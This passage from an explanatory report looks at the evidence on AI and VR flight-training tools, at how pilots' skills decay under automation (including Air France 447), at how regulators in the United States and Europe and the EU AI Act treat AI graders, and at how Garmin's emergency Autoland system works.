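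Both figures are uncertain because the Navy didn't assign students at random. The first 158 recruits practised without VIPER and the next 134 practised with it. About 60% of each group dropped out or failed to finish, for somewhat different reasons. Students without VIPER had competing demands on their time, while many VIPER students left because early versions of the software kept crashing. The VIPER students who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make VIPER look better than it was. But instructors also saw some students switch VIPER off during practice to avoid the crashes, which would make any benefit look smaller.

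Other results were mixed. No VIPER student failed a flight, but the three groups with access to VR did not differ significantly in their odds of failing one. VIPER students repeated 2.27% of their flights, compared with 0.83% in the assigned-VR group, although weather and scheduling can also cause repeats. The two instructors who knew the system best estimated that 20–30% of spoken commands started a manoeuvre the student hadn't asked for. They also found its grading too rigid for the landing pattern, which a pilot can fly correctly in several ways. Of the 15 VIPER students who returned a questionnaire, seven would recommend the system and seven would not.

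The trial gives modest evidence that adding a virtual instructor improves on structured practice alone. It can't provide a transfer ratio because the researchers compared grades, not the hours each group needed to reach a standard. The trial also didn't test whether the benefit lasted.

### Courses that cut flying hours

In *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality-Integrated Flight Training Compared to Traditional Methods*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used records from a large American university flight school to compare 159 private-pilot students on its older course with 421 on a course that included VR. The VR students needed an average of 99.6 flight hours, compared with 116.0 on the older course. About 65% of each group passed the flying part of the final test on the first attempt.

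This is a study of VR and not of an AI instructor, though the software did check students' radio calls automatically. It's useful here because it shows how easily a transfer ratio can mislead. The timetable included about two hours of VR a week for four weeks, or 8 hours in total, although students could repeat modules:

*(116.0 − 99.6) ÷ 8 = 2.05*

Taken literally, the result would mean that each hour in the headset replaced two hours in the aircraft. But the VR students also received 74.5 hours of oral instruction from human instructors, compared with 47.4 on the older course. If the extra 27.1 hours are added to the VR time, each hour replaced only 0.47 aircraft hours. That isn't a true transfer ratio, because talking to an instructor isn't simulator practice, but it shows how much of the saving could have come from the extra human instruction.

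The VR students also trained later than those on the older course, who trained between late 2020 and mid-2021, during the pandemic. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that instructors, weather and aircraft availability may have affected the results. The new course as a whole used less flying time for a similar pass rate, but the study can't show that VR was the reason.

The US Air Force tried a bigger change with Pilot Training Next, which began in 2018. Lewis and Livingston describe it as a testbed for VR, AI and physiological monitoring, intended to shorten basic pilot training from 12 months to six. According to the public radio station WUNC, its students spent 60 hours in aircraft, compared with nearly 200 in the old system.

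AVweb's *Air Force Tries VR Training* reports that 13 of the 15 officers in the first class passed and two returned to the ordinary course, while the five enlisted students completed the programme but went back to their old jobs. The Air Force's training command, AETC, quotes then Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson as saying that trainees usually fly about 10 minutes of a 90-minute first ride, but about 90% of it after more VR practice. Those figures don't measure how well they flew.

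A shorter course counts as a saving only if its graduates reach the same standard. In *The Air Force's Virtual Reality Fighter Training Is Working Best for 5th-Gen Pilots* (2021), an Air Force general named Wills said that students tended to do better in courses for the F-35 and F-22 than in those for older fighters. He couldn't explain the difference, but noted that students heading for the older aircraft sometimes waited six or seven months for a place. Their skills may have faded during the wait, which could explain part of the difference. Several years into the programme, NAWCTSD found that the Air Force had published few results on how its students flew.

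### Guidance through the muscles

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether FlightAxis, their muscle-stimulation system, helps people learn. They randomly assigned 36 people with no experience of flying or flight-simulation games to practise steep turns in a desktop simulator, either alone or with the device. Both groups then flew a test without help, which is the right way to tell whether people have learned or only followed instructions.

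The study's summary reports significantly shorter completion times, which the detailed results don't support. The assisted group sped up more on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Completing a steep turn faster also doesn't necessarily mean flying it better.

The groups differed significantly only in altitude control, with no significant difference in speed control, bank angle or heading. The share of the turn that students flew within the altitude limits changed by 0.21 in the group that practised alone and by 0.02 in the assisted group. Xiang and colleagues treat this as a success for the device, but if a positive number means improvement, which is the natural reading, the students who practised alone improved far more.

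The test took place soon after three short rounds of practice, so it doesn't show what students would remember a week later or do in a real aeroplane. Participants liked the device, giving it an average of 5.67 for overall satisfaction, but that doesn't show that they flew better.

### What tutors in other subjects can tell us

Studies of AI tutors in schools and universities are only indirect evidence about flying, because most concern subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a student can stop and think. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 10 directly measured what people learned, and only one tested whether they remembered it later or could apply it to new material. Most of the others judged the quality of the tutoring or measured how well students did while they had help.

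Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach under the right conditions. In a five-month school trial they describe, students did better on an unassisted final exam when an AI tutor adapted the order of exercises to each of them than when the order was fixed. Another tutor made students more engaged but had no significant short-term advantage over reading. The review also found that a tutor trained to give correct answers tends to give too much away, where a good teacher would often ask a question instead. A student pilot who is always given the answer may not learn to work it out alone, and would discover this in flight.

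### Why good automation makes the pilot's job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the retention problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mostly on industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it can't handle a situation.

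Automation weakens the skill, knowledge and awareness that operators need to take over. Manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Someone flying by hand builds this picture continuously, but someone who has just looked up from a chart has to piece it together. Because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than ordinary operation would demand.

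Bainbridge also cited research showing that people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automatic system bring skills they learned by operating it manually, and that later generations won't have that experience.

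### What airline pilots keep and lose

Bainbridge argued from theory and from work in other industries. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested similar ideas on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. They flew with progressively less automation while the researchers scored their flying and asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about.

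The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. All had trained to fly without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two still practised this even occasionally, but the group made few large errors and corrected them quickly. One exception came after they abandoned an approach and climbed away. They then missed 38% of their speed targets with the flight director on and 6% with it off, so partial automation isn't always easier to handle than none.

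Navigation was much worse. The researchers turned off the flight management computer, which normally follows the route, and had pilots navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. Most could still operate the radio equipment, so they struggled with keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

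The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
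| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many kept following the bad instrument. When the stall warning went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. Half had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instruments in their airline's refresher training did no better than those who hadn't, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

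As Bainbridge would have expected, the pilots' minds also wandered more with the autopilot on. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With only 16 pilots, this can't establish whether mind-wandering weakens flying skills or less skilled pilots' minds wander more.

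The study also has no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it can't prove that they were once better. The co-pilot in the simulator was told not to point out problems, which a real colleague would do. Even so, the pilots were much better at controlling the aircraft by hand than at diagnosing problems. This matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, in which pilots who hadn't flown for four months kept their control skills but lost much of their procedural knowledge.

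Later research makes the hand-flying result less reassuring. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month and use automation heavily, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

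The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, while *Flying the Needles* measured how closely pilots followed the approach path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise without making an error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count. Hand-flying skill fades, but more slowly and perhaps less dangerously than the ability to work out what has gone wrong.

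### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes used to measure airspeed. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

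According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigator, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

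The crew's immediate task was simple in principle. They had to hold a known nose position and power setting while working out which readings to trust. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or manual flying. Control returned to them just as the automation's own data became unreliable, so they had to do the task at its hardest, with no time to prepare.

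The warning system then made matters worse. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, brought the readings back into range and restarted the warning, so a pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but a single accident can't prove it. Other crews had experienced similar airspeed failures in cruise and kept control. The probes, the design of the warning and poor coordination between the pilots all contributed, so more manual practice alone might not have saved the flight. Casner's simulator study suggests that the weakness wasn't unique to this crew. False airspeed readings also caused trouble for experienced pilots in calm conditions at a research centre, although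 most of them did at least lower the nose.

### More practice or more prompting?

An AI instructor could help most with the skills Casner's pilots had lost. Navigation and fault diagnosis depend less on realistic controls than landing does, and Casner and colleagues say there is good evidence that computer-based simulators can keep such skills fresh. The hardware and software for one of the Navy's better VR trainers cost about $50,000, while a traditional simulator costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A pilot could practise a different instrument fault every week without a scheduled session or a human instructor.

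Navy instructors thought their training device modeled flight too inaccurately to teach aerobatics. A device with that weakness could also teach pilots the wrong response to a stall, and repetition would make that response harder to unlearn.

The bigger risk is that students come to depend on prompts. FlightAxis shows the student which instrument to look at. A student who always gets this prompt doesn't have to decide which instruments to check, and many of Casner's pilots failed at that task. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which overly directive physical guidance made learners dependent on it and less able to correct themselves.

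Schools can measure this dependence by testing students with and without the prompts. If a student meets 90% of the targets with help and 70% without, the 20-point gap measures the software's contribution. The gap should shrink during training, and if it doesn't, the student is learning to follow the software.

One way to close the gap is to withdraw help gradually. The AI instructor might first comment on every error, then only on large ones, and finally say nothing until the debrief. VIPER has a mode in which the student flies unassisted and sees the assessment afterwards, but the Navy didn't use it, so the trial didn't test the feature most likely to prevent dependence.

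Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies especially to beginners. Casner and colleagues stress that their findings assume pilots have already mastered manual skills, and that changes to early training could invalidate the findings. The 747 pilots could go years without practice and still fly by hand because they had once learned to do it thoroughly. A student who has relied on prompts since the first lesson may have much less skill to retain.

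None of the trials described here followed pilots taught by an AI instructor until they faced an unexpected failure. Judging by the evidence on practice and forgetting, such software will probably help if it gives pilots more varied problems and then lets them work unaided. If it stays on all the time, students may score well in lessons but struggle without it.

### Training pilots to take over

Training has to include surprise. In an earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), airline pilots handled abnormal events well when the events were presented as they had been in training. They responded less appropriately, and much less consistently, when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly. An engine failure that pilots know will happen just after take-off tests whether they remember the procedure, but not whether they can recognise when to use it.

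Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested a remedy, again in a simulator. Ten pilots practised control problems in an unpredictable order and in varied situations, while another ten practised the same problems predictably. The first group took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a later surprise test. The study was small and did not test pilots in real flight, but it suggests that how quickly students improve during lessons can be a misleading measure of an AI instructor.

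Software could easily vary such exercises by changing the fault, the phase of flight and how long nothing happens beforehand. The quiet period matters because a real handover often comes after hours of uneventful flying. In the drill, pilots should first keep the aircraft under control with a known nose position and power setting, and only then diagnose the fault. They should also have to say which instruments they distrust and why, because the pilots in Casner's study noticed problems far more reliably than they checked them.

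Manual flying needs regular practice too, some of it with the flight director off. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but left the flight director on, and the researchers doubt that this maintains a pilot's instrument scanning skills. For long-haul crews, who make few landings, *Flying the Needles* recommends tailored training or moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. Simulator sessions are easier for most airlines, because manual practice on a passenger flight requires suitable weather and light traffic.

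Pilots who use AI also need to practise rejecting errors such as the Lockheed prototype's invented 65-knot limit. An instructor could plant false advice in a simulator session and ask the student to check each suggestion against the handbook or the instruments. The score has to count both false advice accepted and good advice rejected, because a student could otherwise get full marks by rejecting everything. Students should know beforehand that some of the advice will be false, and the instructor must correct every planted error in the debrief so that nobody takes one into a real cockpit.

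## Who may approve AI training and certify the pilots it produces?

Neither the United States nor Europe issues a licence to an AI instructor. A student may practise freely with one, but the practice counts towards a pilot's licence only under rules regulators wrote for human teachers. The instructor who signs off a student and the examiner who tests her are both supposed to catch mistakes in her training, and that is harder if they use the same software.

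### What the rules reserve for people

In the United States, Part 61 of the federal aviation regulations covers the licensing of pilots and instructors, and Part 141 covers FAA-approved schools. Part 61's *Flight instructor limitations and qualifications* (eCFR) allows an instructor to sign off a student for solo flight only after giving that student the required flight training and deciding that the student can make the flight safely. An instructor who has never flown with the student therefore can't sign, even if the software's report on the student is good.

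Before a solo cross-country flight, the instructor must also find the student's planning, equipment and procedures adequate for the conditions. An instructor who endorses a pilot's instrument proficiency check must have tested that pilot, and instructors may not endorse themselves.

A private pilot training under Part 61 needs at least 40 hours of flight time, including 20 with an instructor. The instructor must then certify that the applicant is ready for the flight test. Part 141 schools can train pilots in fewer hours because the FAA has approved their courses. The FAA can also give such a school examining authority, which lets it test its own graduates instead of sending them to an outside examiner.

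Europe's licensing rules, Part-FCL, require one certificate to instruct and another to examine. A trainee needs at least 45 hours of training for a private pilot licence, including 25 with an instructor. The school then recommends the trainee for the flight test and makes the training records available to the examiner. Part-FCL limits when examiners may test people they have taught, because a teacher who holds a mistaken belief would probably accept the same mistake in the test. Pilots who join an airline take further checks in a simulator, typically once or twice a year.

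### Where software already earns credit

The rules allow software the largest role in ground study. An American student can take a home-study course, online or otherwise, instead of attending classes. In flight training, Part 61 lets a private pilot applicant count up to 2.5 hours in a simulator or training device towards the required 40, and Part-FCL allows up to 5 of the required 45.

Approved American schools can use an advanced training device, which is simpler than a full simulator, for part of the flight training in their course for instructors who want to teach future instructors. The course includes at least 10 hours of flight training, and the eCFR allows up to five of those hours in the device.

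Approving a training device is separate from approving the teaching done in it. The authority qualifies a simulator by how closely it reproduces the aircraft, so an AI instructor in a fully qualified simulator could still invent a speed limit, as the Lockheed prototype did.

EASA intends to close this gap. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives the assessment of training performance as an example of AI in flight training, and shows trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the law that contains Part-FCL among those the agency intends to amend. Halldale reports that EASA will connect its general AI framework, NPA 2025-07, to existing aviation rules through a second proposal.

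### When an AI tool needs its own approval

At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA presented a principle for AI tools used by approved organisations. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it does its job reliably. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The principle comes from a discussion paper and isn't yet a rule, but engineers have long applied a similar test to the tools they use to build avionics software.

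The words "fully" and "independently" make this test demanding. Reading five of 50 quiz questions isn't a full check, and asking the chatbot whether its own answer was right isn't an independent one. Asking another company's chatbot may not help much either. *AeroCopilotBench* found that several language models made the same plausible mistakes in emergency procedures.

A quiz generator is the easiest tool to check. If it produces a fixed set of 100 questions, an instructor who spends two minutes comparing each answer with the aircraft handbook can check them all in about three hours and 20 minutes, and every later student benefits. But if it writes new questions for each student, nobody can check them in advance, so the school would be relying on the software.

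A debrief assistant's output is harder to check. Navi AI says that each of its reports contains 40 to 50 key insights. At a minute each, checking them all against the recordings would take 40 to 50 minutes per flight, which could cancel out the time saved. An instructor who was on the flight can check faster, but no instructor is on board for a student's solo flight. A school could use the report only as a list of moments to discuss and keep it out of sign-off decisions. That reduces the risk, but a student who reads the report at home may still learn something wrong from it before the instructor sees the error.

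An automatic grader should normally need qualification, because people buy one to rely on its grades. Someone could fully verify its output by grading every flight before seeing the machine's grade, but then the grader would save no work.

To qualify an AI grader, a school or manufacturer could test it on flights that several examiners had graded independently. The test should measure how many unsafe students the grader passes and, separately, how many safe students it fails. It should also cover the aircraft, manoeuvres and weather for which the school will use the grader, and the school or manufacturer should repeat it after each software update. EASA asks for broadly similar evidence for AI systems, including representative data and control over which version is in use.

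### One wrong stall speed

Suppose a training aeroplane stalls at 48 knots with its flaps up and at 40 knots with them down, but an AI lesson gives the flaps-up stall speed as 40 knots. A student could easily believe the mistake because the handbook lists both speeds on the same page.

The error matters more in a turn, when the wings must produce extra lift. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*:

*stall speed in the turn ≈ stall speed in straight flight ÷ √(cos φ)*

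At 45 degrees of bank, the aeroplane stalls at about 57 knots, but the student would calculate 48. At 55 knots she would think she had seven knots to spare, though the wings would already have stalled.

Several people have a chance to find the mistake before she becomes an airline pilot.

| Check | How it could expose the error | How the error could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Written test before the first solo | The instructor marks the answer from the handbook | The same AI wrote the answer key |
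| Stall practice with the instructor | The aeroplane stalls with the needle near 48 knots | Both people watch the nose and listen for the warning, not the speed |
| Examiner's questions on the ground | The examiner asks for the speed and knows the right answer | The examiner doesn't ask, or takes the questions and answers from the same AI |
| Stalls in the flight test | The student mentions the wrong speed or lets the aeroplane get too slow | The student reacts correctly to the warning and never needs the number |
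| Airline simulator check | The pilot handles a stall badly because of a wider misunderstanding | The airliner has different speeds, so nobody asks about the training aeroplane |

In the United States, the written test before solo must cover the aircraft's operating limitations, and the instructor must review every wrong answer with the student. If the AI supplied the answer key, the wrong answer of 40 would be marked correct, and the student would fly solo without the instructor reviewing the mistake.

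The aeroplane is the most independent check because its behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's answer key. The green arc on its airspeed indicator usually begins at the flaps-up stall speed, so an instructor can point to it during stall practice and ask why it doesn't start at 40.

The airline check offers little protection against this error. The pilot may have flown many hours alone in small aeroplanes before taking it, and it covers a different aircraft. The airline might also use the same AI product in its training, in which case a general misunderstanding about stalls could also go uncorrected.

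Shared software makes several checks much weaker than they look. Suppose the written test, the instructor and the examiner each miss the error one time in five. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

That is less than one in 100. Now suppose that, in one case in ten, all three rely on the same wrong answer from the AI and are certain to miss it. In the other nine cases they still work independently:

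*0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.107*

The error now survives more than one time in ten, about 13 times as often. These figures are invented, but they show why adding checks wouldn't fix the problem if the checks shared a source. Even perfect care in the other nine cases couldn't bring the total below one in ten. At least one person has to check the number against a source the AI didn't write, such as the handbook. Schools with examining authority need this rule most, because the same management may choose the software for both teaching and testing.

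### Does the EU AI Act cover pilot grading?

The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but sets extra requirements for them, including accuracy and human oversight. One of its high-risk categories covers certain uses in education and vocational training, such as evaluating what students have learned. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "training institution" broadly, to include private schools, adult education and courses that lead to a certificate.

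None of the education examples in the European Commission's guidelines involves pilots. But a flight school fits the description of the education category, so the category probably covers an AI system whose grades help decide whether a pilot passes a course. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

On the European Commission's reading, software is high-risk if it sets a final grade or an intermediate grade that contributes to one, but not if it only gives a student personal feedback. A learning assistant is also high-risk if a teacher later uses its reports in deciding a student's grade, even if its main purpose is to give feedback.

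EASA's principle and the AI Act can therefore lead to different answers for the same tool:

| Tool | EASA's principle | AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz generator | No qualification if an instructor checks every question and answer independently | Not high-risk for practice; high-risk if it also marks tests that count |
| Debrief assistant | Depends on whether anyone relies on unchecked findings in a safety-related decision | Not high-risk for feedback alone; high-risk if its reports are meant to inform grades that count |
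| Automatic grader | Qualification, unless a person independently checks every grade | High-risk if the grade counts, even if an instructor approves it |

EASA's principle and the AI Act treat the grader differently because EASA's principle depends on who checks the output, while the AI Act depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission says a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to be involved. The Act exempts systems that do minor tasks, such as averaging existing grades, but not those that profile individuals, as education software often does.

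A company can't avoid the category by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the software for grading, because the European Commission counts sales material as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A flight school may take on the provider's legal duties if it starts using scores from a debrief assistant meant only for feedback to decide who passes.

The Act applies a stricter rule to AI that infers emotions, banning it in educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. Simvidence only marks unusual behaviour in a pilot's face and voice, but a competitor that labelled a student "frightened" would probably need the safety exception.

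### Why aviation's special treatment may not apply

Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to high-risk AI in certain aviation products. EASA is instead developing requirements for aviation's own rules. But this arrangement, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July, covers AI systems that are high-risk because of their connection to a regulated product. Pilot grading would be high-risk for a different reason, its use in education.

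Under that wording, a drone's collision-avoidance system could receive the special treatment, while software that grades a human pilot would not. The grading software's provider would have to meet all the Act's requirements, and might later have to meet EASA's rules for training tools. An airline that uses AI to grade its own pilots may come under the Act's employment category instead.

These requirements aren't in force yet. The European Commission's new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the adopted law includes both delays. The Act's amendments to aviation law already apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives their start date as 27 July 2026. The ban on inferring emotions has applied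 since February 2025.

A flight school therefore has more than a year before it needs a compliant grader. Systems already on the market may have longer, because the Act generally exempts them until their design changes significantly. A product built on a language model may not keep that exemption for long, since replacing the model could count as such a change.

### Consistent grades or rubber stamps

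The best argument for automatic grading is that instructors disagree about grades. One may pass a steep turn that another would fail, while a program with fixed limits gives the same flight the same grade every time. Students at different schools could then know they had met the same standard.

Consistent grades can still be wrong. A mistake about stall speed in training software misleads every student who uses it, whereas an instructor's mistake misleads only her own students. Strictly consistent grading can also penalise good flying, as Navy instructors found when VIPER graded the landing pattern.

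Software might also ease a shortage of instructors by teaching theory and preparing debriefs, but under the licensing rules it can't replace the required hours with an instructor or the sign-off. Suppose it saves an instructor 20 minutes on each of five lessons a day. The 100 minutes might be enough for one more lesson, if an aircraft is free and the weather is good. American instructors also can't give more than eight hours of flight training in any 24-hour period, so those already close to that limit would gain time but couldn't fly more lessons.

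The same shortage makes careless approval more likely. An instructor with another student waiting has a reason to accept the AI's grade, especially if the last 50 grades looked right. In Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, training managers warned of "cognitive erosion", in which people who rely on AI lose the ability to think critically without it. They wanted AI to support instructors and evaluators without replacing them, and to explain why it marked something wrong. They also wanted a logbook of the AI's decisions, and instructors to check AI-written material before students see it. These are opinions, not research findings, but they address the right weakness, because an instructor's signature doesn't show whether the instructor checked anything.

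Schools can test whether instructors check the machine's grades independently by having them record their own grades first. If the grader is already qualified, schools can do this for only some flights, but they should choose those flights at random so that nobody can predict which ones will be checked. They could also plant a few wrong grades in the system, count how many the instructors catch, and correct the rest before they reach a student's record. An instructor who approves most of the planted errors is no longer providing an independent check.

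Under American rules, a flight instructor can qualify to train new instructors by having prepared at least five applicants for flight tests in the past two years, with at least 80% passing on the first attempt. A similar test could also be used for AI products, which could provide a much larger record if thousands of students used them. Manufacturers could publish first-attempt pass rates for comparable students with and without the software, provided that outside examiners gave the tests without using the same software.

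AI could also make grading more consistent without grading any students. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for unusual patterns in instructors' past grades, such as an instructor suddenly marking a familiar exercise much lower than before, and leaves a person to investigate. The draft guidelines exempt such tools from the high-risk category. For a flight school, this would be a better first purchase than an automatic grader, because instructors would still have to judge each flight themselves and the software would help catch their mistakes.

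## How does an emergency system take control and land an aircraft?

Garmin Autoland, the best-known emergency takeover system, is meant for when nobody on board can fly the aircraft, such as when the only pilot has passed out. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The F-16 fighter has a narrower system that pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. Some airliners can descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, but they leave the landing to the crew.

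Garmin, an American avionics company, got the idea for Autoland from a 1999 accident. A Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, and won its first certification in May 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system, including nearly 250 retrofits. Many are turboprops and small jets that their owners fly without a second pilot, so a pilot's heart attack could leave the passengers with no one to land the plane.

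### From activation to engine shutdown

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start automatically if the cabin loses pressure, if the pilot flies erratically or if the pilot does nothing for too long. A pilot who becomes disoriented in cloud, for example, first feels a gentle nudge on the controls. According to AOPA's *Hands off*, the autopilot levels the aircraft if the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, and Autoland takes over if the pilot still doesn't intervene.

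A short delay gives people time to cancel an accidental activation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, puts it at up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation. The rest of the sequence runs as follows:

1. Autoland sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice broadcasts a mayday call on the pilot's last radio frequency.
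2. The aircraft flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or an obstacle is close, so that controllers can move other traffic.
3. Autoland chooses an airport and broadcasts the aircraft's position, its destination, the runway and the minutes left until landing. It repeats the details on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz.
4. It flies to the start of the final approach. If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles there to lose height.
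5. It follows a GPS approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and raises the nose just before touchdown.
6. It keeps to the centreline, brakes to a stop and, on most types, shuts down the engines. It then broadcasts that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

Much of the development work went into the last 200 feet. Twin & Turbine (2019) describes how Garmin's engineers set up virtual runways 5,000 feet above the plains of Kansas and "landed" on them hundreds of times. GPS alone gave mixed results, so they added a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The system first landed on a real runway in February 2016, and by spring 2019 the company had made 800 test flights in the Piper.

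### How it chooses an airport

Autoland selects from airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the aircraft's remaining fuel if that is less. The airport needs a published GPS approach and a runway long and wide enough for the aircraft. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the system is unlikely to select a government airfield, an airport with more than 15 million passengers a year, or one with a very steep approach, such as London City.

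It then compares the remaining airports using weights that Garmin's engineers assigned to factors such as weather, wind, distance and runway length. Garmin hasn't published the weights, but a simple version would look like this:

*score = (0.4 × runway) + (0.4 × weather) + (0.2 × closeness)*

Suppose the nearest airport has a short runway and a strong crosswind, and rates 4, 3 and 10 out of 10 on the three factors, for an overall score of 4.8. A more distant airport with a long runway and light winds might rate 9, 9 and 6, for a score of 8.4, so Autoland would choose the more distant one. The real calculation takes about three-tenths of a second, according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. If the weather at the chosen airport later gets too bad, the system picks another and broadcasts the change.

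### What passengers see and how a pilot takes back control

Once Autoland starts, the cockpit screens switch from a pilot's display to one for passengers. According to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*, they show a simplified map, plain labels for speed and altitude, a warning to keep hands and feet away from the controls, and a reminder to fasten seat belts. After landing, the screens show instructions for opening the cabin door.

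A front-seat passenger with a headset can talk to air traffic control by following prompts on a touchscreen. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company worried about frantic passengers interfering with the flight. The touchscreen keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

A pilot who recovers can regain control at any time by pressing that same button or the autopilot button on the instrument panel. Autoland can't distinguish a recovered pilot from a panicking passenger, so either one can disconnect it. If a passenger does so by mistake, a message explains how to turn it back on.

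### What Autoland can't handle

Autoland needs a working aircraft. It can't restart a failed engine or add fuel, and it may not work if something blocks the controls. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland*, a commentary written before certification, notes that an unconscious pilot slumped over the yoke could block them. The author expected that if the engine stopped on the way, the autopilot would keep enough speed to avoid a stall as the aircraft descended, probably to a wheels-up landing in a field.

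Autoland can continue despite smaller faults. If the radar altimeter fails, it uses GPS for height, and if a brake servo fails, it lands without braking. It does need the autothrottle and the motor that moves the nose up and down. If the GPS signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight until the signal returns, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

The system also can't detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions. It isn't linked to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, so other aircraft have to avoid it. It may land against the direction of other traffic, and it won't abandon a landing if a vehicle is on the runway. Newer software checks notices of closed runways, but the Civil Aviation Authority warns that some aircraft still have older versions that don't.

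Most of these gaps are tolerable because Autoland broadcasts its plan early enough for controllers to clear the airspace and the runway. This is probably why the system gives priority to airports with a control tower. At a small airfield without a tower, safety depends on every nearby pilot listening to the right frequency.

### Is any part of it learned?

Every published account describes Autoland as rule-based automation. Its engineers told Plane & Pilot that they built decision trees and weighted each factor. The Air Current calls the system deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing under the same conditions, and reports that Garmin needed an algorithm for choosing airports whose decisions it could explain. Garmin also uses synthetic speech, but even if that voice was trained on recordings, it would have no part in choosing the airport or flying the aircraft.

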